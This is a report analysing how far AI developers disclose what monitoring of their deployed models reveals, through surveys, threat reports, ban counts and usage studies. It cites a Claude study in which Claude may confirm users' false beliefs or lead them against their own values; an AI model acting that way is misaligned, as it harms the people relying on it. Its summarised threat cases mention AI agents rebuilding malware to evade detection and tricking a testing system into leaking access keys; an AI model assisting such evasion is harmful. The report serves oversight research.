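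Flaw reports are only indirect evidence about monitoring, because they come from outsiders rather than from a company's own records. Developers might share them more readily than monitoring findings, since an outside researcher's report need not contain any customer's conversations. If developers seldom share even these reports, they may well be more reluctant to share what they learn from monitoring. But developers could also reasonably be more secretive about flaws, because a flaw report can serve as instructions for an attack until the developer fixes the problem, while a statistic on how many accounts a company closed for fraud cannot.

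### What public documents leave out

Reviews based on public documents miss anything that companies share in private. Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly call for companies to share information privately. If that continues, companies could share more of their findings while their scores for public disclosure stay the same.

A low score is weak evidence that a company does not share its findings. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight White House commitments required companies to make anything public. A company may have kept the others without leaving evidence that the scorers could find, and it may not be free to reveal what it has told a government or another company. Fourteen of the 16 companies scored zero for sharing with the government, which means that the scorers found no adequate public evidence of such sharing.

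High scores have a different weakness, because reviewers usually have to take a company's word for what it does. Careful reviewers can catch claims that are too vague. Salesforce, for instance, cited its rewards for people who find security flaws as proof that it had kept one commitment, but Wang and colleagues gave it no credit because it did not specify that the rewards covered its AI systems. If Salesforce had said so, the scorers could not have tested the claim from its documents.

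Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for helpful steps when their other conduct worked against the same goal. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, while noting that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They recommend that companies report on how they have kept their promises, for example six months after making them, in a form that outsiders can verify.

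Published findings are also hard to verify from outside the company. A reader can check whether a threat report is clear and consistent, and may be able to confirm parts of it from other sources, such as a social media company that removed the same fraudsters' accounts. But a reviewer would need access to the developer's own records to find out whether it left out its most embarrassing cases or correctly counted the accounts it closed.

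## What companies say when they are asked

Nobody appears to have published a survey that asks AI developers directly whether they share summaries of their monitoring findings. The closest substitutes are a non-profit's questionnaire about safety policies and a voluntary reporting scheme that the G7 governments support.

Academic researchers have questioned many people who work on AI in companies, but mostly about topics other than sharing what monitoring finds. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 such studies, of which 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys. The main findings concern work inside companies, such as whether staff have enough training and support. When staff deal with people outside the company, such as data annotators, users and experts, they mostly seem to gather information rather than share it.

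Even research on monitoring has focused on the technical work. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners worldwide about the faults in running systems, how they detect and fix them, and what tools they would like. If asked, engineers like these might not know what their employer's lawyers or policy staff have told a government.

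### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading developers on their safety practices. The Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, emailed the companies a 35-question survey in April 2026 and published the answers in July. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai responded. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

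Sixteen of the questions are about whistleblowing. The rest cover testing before release, the company's own use of its models, and its safety policies and teams. No question covers what the company has learned from monitoring its released models, or whom it has told.

Question 29 comes closest, asking whether the company has a "formal, written policy that requires notifying external authorities" if safety testing shows that a model exceeds the company's threshold for unacceptable risk, the level at which its own rules forbid deployment. The policy would have to apply even to a model that the company never releases. A company could answer that it has no such policy, that it must notify a regulator, that it must also inform the public once this is safe, or "other".

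The Future of Life Institute asked the same question for the previous edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), which covered eight companies and also received five responses. The last column of the table gives each company's 2026 grade for "Information Sharing", one of the index's six areas.

| Company | Answer in 2025 | Answer in 2026 | Information Sharing grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Other: notifies the US government when a model needs stricter safeguards | Left blank | B+ |
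| OpenAI | No policy | No policy | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Left blank | Other: aims to inform governments of some serious risks | B- |
| Meta | No survey response | Left blank | D+ |
| Z.ai | Must notify a regulator | Must notify a regulator | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No survey response | No survey response | D |
| xAI | No policy | No survey response | D |
| DeepSeek | No survey response | No survey response | D- |
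| Mistral | Not in the index | No survey response | D- |

Only OpenAI and Z.ai answered the question in both editions of the survey, and neither changed its answer. The results differ between editions because other companies skipped the question or the whole survey in one of them, so the answers do not show a trend.

Even a full set of answers would reveal little about what companies find through monitoring, because the question is about tests. A company could be required to report every failed safety test to a regulator and still not disclose how many fraudsters use its chatbot.

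A written policy is not a good guide to what a company does, either. OpenAI has no policy of the kind described in question 29, but the Future of Life Institute lists nine threat reports that OpenAI published between February 2024 and February 2026, though it appears to list one of them twice. Z.ai has such a policy, but the Institute cites no case in which Z.ai reported anything. The Institute's entry on Z.ai's incident reporting describes Chinese regulations in the same words as its entries for Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Z.ai may well have reported incidents to regulators privately.

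The Institute's evidence sheet also makes OpenAI's answer look broader than it was. In a section on serious incidents, under commitments to notify governments, the sheet records that OpenAI has "no written requirement to notify any external body". The wording comes from the first option in question 29, but the sheet omits that option's condition about safety tests. The Institute did not ask OpenAI whether it has a policy on reporting misuse.

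Blank answers are even harder to interpret, because the Institute let companies skip any question they found difficult or inconvenient. Anthropic left question 29 blank in 2026, although it had described a policy the year before and has since published a document on how it will report serious incidents to the authorities. It also skipped a question about how much access it gave outside testers. Meta's safety framework promises to give authorities a summary of certain risk assessments "as appropriate". Counting either company as having no policy would be a mistake.

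The survey is also unlikely to reveal private sharing. The Institute publishes all the responses and tells companies not to include confidential information, so a company that had privately given its findings to a government could not safely say what it had shared. A confidential survey would be more likely to reveal such sharing.

Companies know that the experts grading them will read their answers, so they have a reason to present themselves well. This makes unflattering answers more believable than flattering ones. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged that it had no notification policy and that outside testers finished their work only after many of its own employees had begun using the model.

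The published answers appear to contain at least one mistake. OpenAI's column includes an answer about late changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, that matches Google DeepMind's answer word for word. OpenAI's answer to question 29 probably doesn't have the same problem, because it also appears in the evidence sheet and matches the 2025 answer.

When asked about emergencies, the companies said slightly more about what happens after release. Z.ai said it had set up 24-hour contacts with government agencies for particular risks, but did not say whether it had ever used them. OpenAI mentioned that it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o after finding that the model flattered users too much. This is a finding about a deployed model, but OpenAI had already published it.

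### What the Information Sharing grade measures

The Future of Life Institute bases its Information Sharing grade on ten indicators. Only one, "Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications", deals directly with what companies learn about incidents and misuse. It covers companies' promises to share this information with governments, other companies or the public, as well as their records of having done so. The indicator includes large-scale misuse and near misses.

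Two other indicators cover whether the company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and whether it publishes a detailed account of how its models should behave. Three cover whether it has joined international schemes: the G7 reporting framework, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the safety commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The remaining four are about answering the Institute's survey, endorsing a statement against developing superintelligence, speaking publicly about extreme risks, and supporting or opposing safety laws.

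The index counts responses to both the survey and the G7 framework, so a company can improve its evidence just by filling in questionnaires. The superintelligence statement is the Institute's own, so that indicator partly measures agreement with the organisation that runs the index.

Seven outside experts grade the companies, though not every expert grades every area. Each grader reads the evidence and gives each company a single letter grade for Information Sharing, weighing the ten indicators as they see fit. The Institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. Because nobody grades incident reporting separately, a reader cannot tell how much it contributed to Anthropic's B+ or Mistral's D-.

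It may have contributed very little. The panel's published comments on this area discuss system prompts, lobbying and the gap between what company leaders say about risk and what their companies do. They do not discuss incident or misuse reports, although the Institute praises OpenAI's regular threat reports elsewhere in the index. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both received a B-, even though the evidence sheet lists only one public report on misuse from Google. Z.ai, the only company that said it must notify a regulator of a failed safety test, received a D.

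Changes in the grade are equally hard to explain. Between the two editions, Google DeepMind rose from C to B- and Meta from D- to D+, while the other six companies graded both times fell, including Anthropic, which went from A- to B+. The ten indicators stayed the same, but two experts left the panel and another joined. Most companies' lower grades are not evidence that they shared fewer monitoring findings.

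The Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also says that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor safety practice. For example, the four companies that did not answer the survey may have nothing to report, or may prefer not to share what they have.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In October 2023, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 governments published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions include monitoring for vulnerabilities after release, reporting publicly and sharing information. In February 2025, the OECD launched a framework for organisations to report how they follow the code, and it publishes their reports in full.

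The first version of the framework had seven parts, including one on organisational governance and incident management. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* summarises the first 19 reports, which organisations submitted between February and April 2025. All the participants reported using several layers of protection against risks. The OECD gives real-time monitoring as an example of these layers but does not say how many participants use it.

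The OECD says that "several companies" publish updates about incidents and take part in initiatives to exchange information about threats. This is the closest any of these exercises comes to an answer, and it suggests that at least some companies share some findings. But the OECD doesn't name or count the companies in its summary, or describe the updates, which could be anything from a notice of an hour-long outage to a detailed account of a fraud.

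The OECD also found that companies with consumer products often publish documents about their models, while companies that sell to other businesses often give this information to their clients privately. If companies that sell to businesses share their monitoring findings the same way, reviews of public documents will underestimate how much they share.

The participants also vary, from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to Japanese telecommunications companies, small advisory firms and a preparatory school. What is true of most of them may not apply to the companies with the largest records of chatbot use.

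The OECD (2025) announced its full analysis that September under a headline about growing transparency efforts. A first round of reports is weak evidence of growth, because there is no earlier round to compare it with. Participants could describe how their practices had changed, but the OECD would have to rely on their word.

The OECD gives two different figures for the number of reports this analysis covered. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, OECD, 2025) gives 20, but a later OECD web page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, says the same paper analysed 25. The paper's own figure is more likely to be right, since *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, counts 19 responses in April 2025.

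The figure of 25 is probably a later total. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, reports that 25 organisations had published reports by 4 May 2026. It also mentions 20 organisations that tried out the framework in a separate pilot in 2024.

The Future of Life Institute found no report from Meta, Mistral or xAI, all of which are based in G7 countries. It also found none from Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai, which it notes are based outside the G7. Some organisations outside the G7 can take part, and the first participants included ones from Israel, South Korea and Romania. However, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation's home jurisdiction has to meet at least one of several conditions. The Chinese companies may not have been eligible, so their absence is weaker evidence about their openness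 than Meta's is.

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, mainly to attract smaller organisations. The new version is simpler and more structured, covers newer technology such as AI agents, and has separate questions for companies that develop models and for those that build applications or use AI systems. Participants in the first round had asked for more structured answers, such as drop-down menus. Structured answers could let the OECD count how many developers share information about incidents, instead of reporting that "several" do.

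But the framework's questions still cover organisations' practices and policies, including those on incident reporting and information sharing, rather than what the organisations have found. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 by its launch, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as the online retailer Zalando and the Paris transport operator RATP. Organisations had to submit their reports by 1 September 2026 to guarantee inclusion in the OECD's next analysis.

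### Whether companies that use AI monitor it

Companies can share findings only if they monitor their systems, and many businesses that use AI may not. TRENDS Research & Advisory, a think tank in Abu Dhabi, cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored their deployed AI systems for accuracy, misuse and drift (a change in a system's inputs or performance over time). Among small companies, only 9% did.

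These figures most likely come from Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), whose respondents mostly planned to use AI on a modest scale. Over the following year, 42% intended to introduce one or two uses of generative AI, and another 35% intended three to five. A business with one internal chatbot has much less reason to set up a monitoring team than OpenAI does, so the low figures are weak evidence about large developers.

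When a developer cannot monitor how its model is used, as with IBM's Granite, and the customer doesn't monitor its own use either, nobody has any findings to share.

Companies' accounts of their monitoring can also be compared with how problems come to light. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 AI incidents and found that the organisations' own monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases had revealed the other 456.

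The researchers also rated how well the incidents aligned with NIST's framework for managing AI risks. Alignment was high or moderate for 95.8% of the internally detected incidents, compared with 58.1% of the others. They caution that 24 incidents is a small sample, and that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways.

Researchers can study only the incidents they know about, and they are unlikely to hear of a problem that a company notices early, fixes and tells nobody about. This could explain why the figure of 5% seems to contradict the OECD participants' descriptions of careful, layered monitoring. In the study of cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, automated monitors apparently caught most of the incidents. The two studies may cover very different kinds of incident, so the gap between them does not measure how much companies conceal, but it is what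 one would expect if companies detect many problems that the public never hears about.

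## What developers have published about misuse and use

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI regularly publish cases of misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish some enforcement statistics and studies of how people use their chatbots. But these publications rarely give a rate for anything harmful.

### Threat reports

Anthropic released its latest threat report on 10 September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*). It describes operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion), surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train another model). The previous report came out in November 2025.

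For a typical hacking case, Anthropic describes who the attackers seem to be, whom they attacked and what they used Claude for at each stage. One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and thinks is linked to the Russian state, spied on Ukrainian and other European governments. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach particular guests' phones and laptops. For several cases, Anthropic also lists "indicators of compromise", such as internet addresses the attackers used, which other organisations can look for in their own records.

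In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal group tricked an AI company's automated testing system into handing over its access keys for several developers' models. The group then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. Other companies that run similar testing systems can use the published account to guard against these methods.

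However, Anthropic warns that the cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found and "aren't typical misuse". They don't show whether hacking is more common than fraud, or whether either is becoming more common.

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024. For the first two years, it usually collected several cases into each report and published one about every four months. It published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) on 21 February 2025, another report with the same title on 5 June, and two more reports in October 2025 and February 2026. The last of these, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers seven operations, including four influence campaigns and two scams.

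Since June 2026, OpenAI has published shorter reports more often. It released one on Chinese influence operations that month, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) on 31 July, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) on 25 August. The most recent, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that the Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people who, according to OpenAI, apparently did not know whom they were working for.

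OpenAI's cases also follow a pattern. Its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. For each group, OpenAI explains who the operators seem to be and what they asked ChatGPT to do. It also assesses the impact, and reports that most of the social media posts it identified got little or no response. But it doesn't say how many accounts it banned in either group.

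Google's reports come from Google Threat Intelligence Group, which investigates security threats of all kinds. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was published on 8 September, following an issue in May. It covers misuse of Google's Gemini models and of other companies' AI tools. A case in the tracker may therefore come from Google's wider security work rather than from monitoring its own models.

Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai do not appear to have published any comparable series about misuse of their models. Meta has long reported on deceptive networks, but those reports concern Facebook and Instagram. Most of these companies release open-weight models, but most also run their own chatbots.

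Even a company that publishes every case it finds may describe only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which accompanied the February report, notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work. If the other developers publish nothing, the public may never learn how attackers used their models.

### Enforcement statistics

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans in each half-year. It reported 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year.

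| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

The 2024 figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), an earlier version of the same web page. Anthropic doesn't explain the jump in 2026 where it reports the figures, and several explanations are plausible.

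Anthropic's count of bans may now include bans for more kinds of violation. In August 2025, Anthropic described the bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy. By January 2026, it had added to that description breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries may use Claude. It may have started counting these bans, or it may only have described the same count more fully. Either way, the total can include people who only signed up from an unsupported country as well as people who committed fraud.

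Networks of fake accounts could also explain much of the increase. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to Claude where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and such services replace each account that Anthropic bans. Three hundred networks of that size would account for more than half of the bans in early 2026, so the number of bans isn't a reliable measure of how many people misused Claude.

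Some attackers use other people's accounts. Anthropic's September threat report describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. An attacker like that may never have an account of their own for Anthropic to ban.

Some bans are mistakes. People appealed about 3.5% of Anthropic's bans in each of the last two periods, but a larger share of appeals succeeded in the more recent one. Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025, about 3% of appeals, and 42,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly 11%. It may have made proportionally more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to correct them. Some of the appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

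OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of reports that OpenAI has made to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives companies' legally required reports of child sexual abuse material. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. According to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, it made 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and 947 in the first half of 2024. OpenAI's page gives no total for bans or appeals.

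Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, about an eighth of OpenAI's figure. ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, and the companies may count reports differently, so the gap doesn't show that Claude's users are less likely to share such material. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains that the company may send several reports about the same user or image, and that its total includes follow-up reports.

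Anthropic's breakdown shows how much the count depends on the detection method. Of its reports, 12,614 came from matching uploaded images against known abuse images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for material nobody has catalogued. A company that used only image matching would have missed the second group. Another 193 reports concerned other offences, such as grooming. The three figures add up to 254 fewer than the total, a gap Anthropic does not explain.

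At least 84% of the reports concern existing images that someone uploaded, so they are evidence that some users possess illegal images, not that Claude helped to make them. It is harder to tell whether reports are rising or falling, because for the second half of 2025 Anthropic published the number of pieces of content it had reported (5,005) instead of the number of reports.

Google also publishes statistics on its reports to NCMEC, but Briefly notes that they don't show how many of the reports relate to AI. Because the totals cover the whole company, readers can learn little about Gemini from them.

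Anthropic and OpenAI also publish counts of the requests for user data they get from governments, including the police. The second half of 2025 is the latest period for which both have published figures.

| Type of request, July–December 2025 | Anthropic: received | Anthropic: gave data | OpenAI: received | OpenAI: gave data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, such as prompts and answers | 2 | 2 | 75 | 62 |
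| Other account records | 20 | 7 | 224 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data. The figures for OpenAI come from its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, and they have since grown. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 requests for content, 620 for other records and 28 in emergencies. These figures help show how often governments seek people's conversations with chatbots, but they don't cover what the companies found by monitoring their systems.

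EU law requires both companies to publish further figures on their content moderation in Europe. Every company reports in the same categories, which should make comparison easier, but the categories were designed for services such as social media. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law, from May to December 2025, and the company says the official templates don't always suit a service like Claude.

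Readers could easily misunderstand OpenAI's numbers. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts two actions if it removes an item and closes the account behind it, and it records a warning to a user as a suspension. It sorts complaints by what the complainant alleged, even if its reviewers later decided that the content broke a different rule or none. OpenAI cautions that the data may not be comparable between companies or from year to year.

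### Why more bans need not mean more misuse

The number of accounts a company bans for fraud can rise even as fraud becomes rarer. In the invented figures below, a company's published annual count rises from 500 to 1,800, which could make fraud appear to have more than tripled, although it became rarer. The figures assume that each fraudster has one account and that the company never bans anyone by mistake.

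| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 30 million |
| Fraudsters | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Fraudsters per 100,000 users | 20 | 10 |
| Share of fraudsters caught | 25% | 60% |
| Accounts banned | 500 | 1,800 |
| Bans per 100,000 users | 5 | 6 |

The number of bans is the number of users, multiplied by the share of them who commit fraud, multiplied by the share of fraudsters the company catches. In this example, the number of users tripled in the second year and the share of fraudsters caught was multiplied by 2.4, so bans rose to 3.6 times their earlier number even though the share of users who committed fraud halved.

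Dividing bans by the number of users corrects for growth but not for better detection. Bans per 100,000 users rose from five to six even though fraud per user fell by half. To find out whether fraud is rising, the company would also have to estimate how many fraudsters it misses, for example by having people check a random sample of accounts its software did not flag.

The number of published cases is even less informative because it depends on how many investigations a company can staff and how many it chooses to publish. A company could describe ten frauds, or none, in both years of the example.

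Anthropic has come closer to measuring a trend in hacking. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on how dangerous the user seemed, how much Claude had contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share rated at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

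These percentages are shares of the accounts that the company had already caught and then selected for study. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify the methods used. Users who do more leave more detail behind, so the sample may contain too many dangerous users. In 2025, Anthropic banned about 2.1 million accounts for all reasons, roughly 2,600 for every account in the study.

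Guru and colleagues conclude that more people are using AI for hacking and that their activity is becoming riskier. There is some support for the second claim, since users increasingly asked for help with tasks that make sense only inside a network they have already broken into. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. The sample was also selected, so a rising share of dangerous accounts in it does not show that the total number of these users grew.

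### How Clio studies conversations

Companies know more about ordinary use of their chatbots, partly because they can study it in large random samples. Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system Anthropic built to do this without its staff having to read the conversations. It works in five steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and writes a short description of what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other personal details.
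2. Another program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts them into groups, or clusters.
3. Claude gives each cluster a title and a summary, such as "help with writing cover letters", again leaving out personal details.
4. The system discards clusters that come from too few users, since these might identify somebody. Claude also checks the remaining summaries for private information.
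5. Claude arranges the clusters into broader topics, which staff can browse.

In Clio's output, someone who asks for help with a letter to a particular landlord might appear only as one of thousands of people in a cluster about housing disputes. Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations that they had generated on known topics, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Real conversations may be harder to classify, and a summary describes only what people typed, not what they did with the answers.

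Anthropic ran its Clio system on a million conversations with Claude. Building websites and apps was the largest category, at more than 10%, and education accounted for more than 7%. Clio also found misuse, including many accounts that were sending similarly worded prompts to produce spam meant to raise websites' search rankings. None of these conversations looked suspicious by itself, but together they formed a cluster, and Anthropic removed the accounts. For safety work like this, staff evidently have to be able to trace a cluster back to the accounts in it.

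Clio also showed that Anthropic's other monitoring tools had wrongly flagged some harmless conversations, such as requests for help with CVs or with planning fights in the game Dungeons & Dragons, and had missed some harmful ones that involved translation. Publishing these mistakes was unusually candid, and is useful to any developer with similar tools. But Anthropic did not publish an estimate, made with Clio, of how many of the million conversations involved fraud, hacking or spam.

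### What the usage studies found

Anthropic has since used Clio to study the effects of AI on work. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2025) matched conversations to an official US list of the tasks that make up each occupation. About 37% of the conversations concerned computing and mathematics, mostly programming. In 57% of conversations, people used Claude to help them learn or improve their own work, and in the other 43% they had it do the task for them. Anthropic has updated this research several times, so this is one of the few areas where outsiders can follow a developer's findings over time.

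OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), covers the whole period since ChatGPT's launch. It used AI models to classify about a million messages without any person reading them. By June 2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year before. Only about 4% concerned programming, and about 2% relationships or personal reflection.

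Claude and ChatGPT seem to attract different users. Programming accounts for a far larger share of conversations with Claude than of messages to ChatGPT, although the studies used different categories and units. A finding about one chatbot may therefore not hold for another, which is one reason to want several developers to publish their findings.

Neither study was designed to find misuse. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users whose accounts OpenAI had banned, which is sensible in a study of ordinary use but removes many of the people who would matter most in a study of misuse.

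### Rates of possible harm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives one of the few available estimates of how many users may be at risk. It reports three percentages for users active in a given week and three for messages.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
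| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. The same person may belong to more than one group.

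The table also shows that the problem looks larger or smaller depending on whether a company counts users or messages. OpenAI published both the share of users who showed signs of suicidal intent and the share of messages that did. The share of users was three times as large, possibly because most of what a distressed person types is about something else. A company that wanted to make the problem look smaller could truthfully publish only the share of messages.

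OpenAI warned that its estimates could change considerably as its methods improve, because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. With so many users, some would be in crisis even without a chatbot. To find out whether ChatGPT made things better or worse, researchers would need to follow people over time or compare them with similar people who don't use it.

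Anthropic estimated in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) that 2.9% of conversations involved emotional support or personal advice. It later published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which looked for conversations in which Claude might leave people less able to think or act for themselves. In a sample of about 1.5 million conversations, roughly one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a false belief about being persecuted. In about one in 6,000, Claude might lead people to act against their own values.

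Both companies have used automated tools to estimate the rates of sensitive and fairly rare problems without publishing anyone's conversations. These estimates cover possible harm to users. Neither company has published anything as precise about users who deliberately harm others through fraud, hacking or influence operations.

OpenAI researchers quoted by CyberScoop estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to carry them out. They also said that people use it to spot and avoid scams "millions of times a month". If both statements count uses in the same way, scammers must be using ChatGPT at least several hundred thousand times a month. OpenAI published the ratio, which makes the product look helpful, but not this number.

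### What companies choose to publish

The table summarises what the largest publishers have disclosed. "None known" applies only to a company's AI models, since some of these companies publish statistics about other products.

| Developer | Cases of misuse | Counts | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, latest in September 2026 | Bans, appeals, child-safety reports, government requests, EU moderation | Possible harm to users, but not misuse |
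| OpenAI | Yes, latest in October 2026 | Child-safety reports, government requests, EU moderation | Possible harm to users, but not misuse |
| Google | Yes, latest in September 2026 | Child-safety reports, with no separate figure for AI | None known |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Z.ai | None known | None known | None known |

Companies decide which cases to write up, and the cases they choose are not necessarily the most common or the most harmful. Three of OpenAI's four reports between June and October 2026 were about influence operations. Such operations may be a small part of the misuse OpenAI finds, but they suit public reports because the operators post their material on social media, where OpenAI can take screenshots of it, and no victim's privacy is at stake. A company could publish much less about someone who uses a chatbot to harass a former partner.

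Companies may also have a commercial interest in the cases they publish. One of the two groups in OpenAI's June report had criticised the building of data centres in the United States, which OpenAI needs for its business. The other had criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and OpenAI linked it to a network on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI published the tariff case even though it placed the campaign in the lowest category of a scale measuring how far influence campaigns spread. In its September report, Anthropic accuses Chinese competitors, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of copying its models. These accounts may well be accurate, and both companies had legitimate reasons to warn people. But a company has less reason to publicise a case in which its own safeguards failed badly.

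Outsiders can check some of what the companies publish. Anyone can look for the social media posts that OpenAI reproduces, and OpenAI says that X had independently suspended some of the accounts. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft described the same method of attacking hotel guests through Wi-Fi that Anthropic attributes to GTG-20006. OpenAI began investigating the scam network described in its July report after a tip from WhatsApp, which had presumably seen some of the same activity.

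The news articles by Antoniuk and Constantin mostly repeat what the companies had written and attribute it to them. This coverage makes the findings better known but adds little independent evidence, so several articles about one threat report still count as only one source.

These checks work only for cases that a company has chosen to publish. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators share what they learn with governments, other security teams and the public "when relevant". Anthropic decides what is relevant, and it does not publish a list of the investigations it has not shared.

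## Findings shared privately with companies, governments, police and investigators

Developers also pass on information that the public never sees. Six large companies have agreed to warn one another about certain dangers, some developers let government institutes test their models, and OpenAI reports some users to the police. Outsiders usually know that these arrangements exist but not what information has been shared. The most detailed evidence comes from two events in 2026, a mass shooting in Canada and a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents.

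### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023 to build trusted ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. Its members did not sign an information-sharing agreement until March 2025. Their experts and lawyers had spent the previous year deciding what it should cover and arranging legal protections, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement allows the six members to share three categories of information with one another, but sharing is voluntary, so a member can keep any finding to itself.

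| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to confuse a model, corrupted training data |
| Threats | Attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission | Possible attackers, their methods, technical traces they leave |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, models acting on their own |

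The Forum deliberately kept this scope narrow, and much of what developers find by monitoring their products falls outside it. "Threats" means threats to the models themselves. A gang that used ChatGPT to write fake job offers would not obviously fit any category unless it had also found a way around the model's safeguards. The same is true of most influence campaigns and signs of distress among users. State-backed hackers who used Claude to spy on governments would fit better, because the capabilities of concern include offensive cyberattacks. The Forum's examples do not include figures on how common any kind of misuse is.

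Some of the information the agreement covers does not come from monitoring. A company can discover a jailbreak by paying people to look for one, and it often learns about a dangerous capability by testing a model before release. Members could therefore share a lot under the agreement without telling one another much about what their users do.

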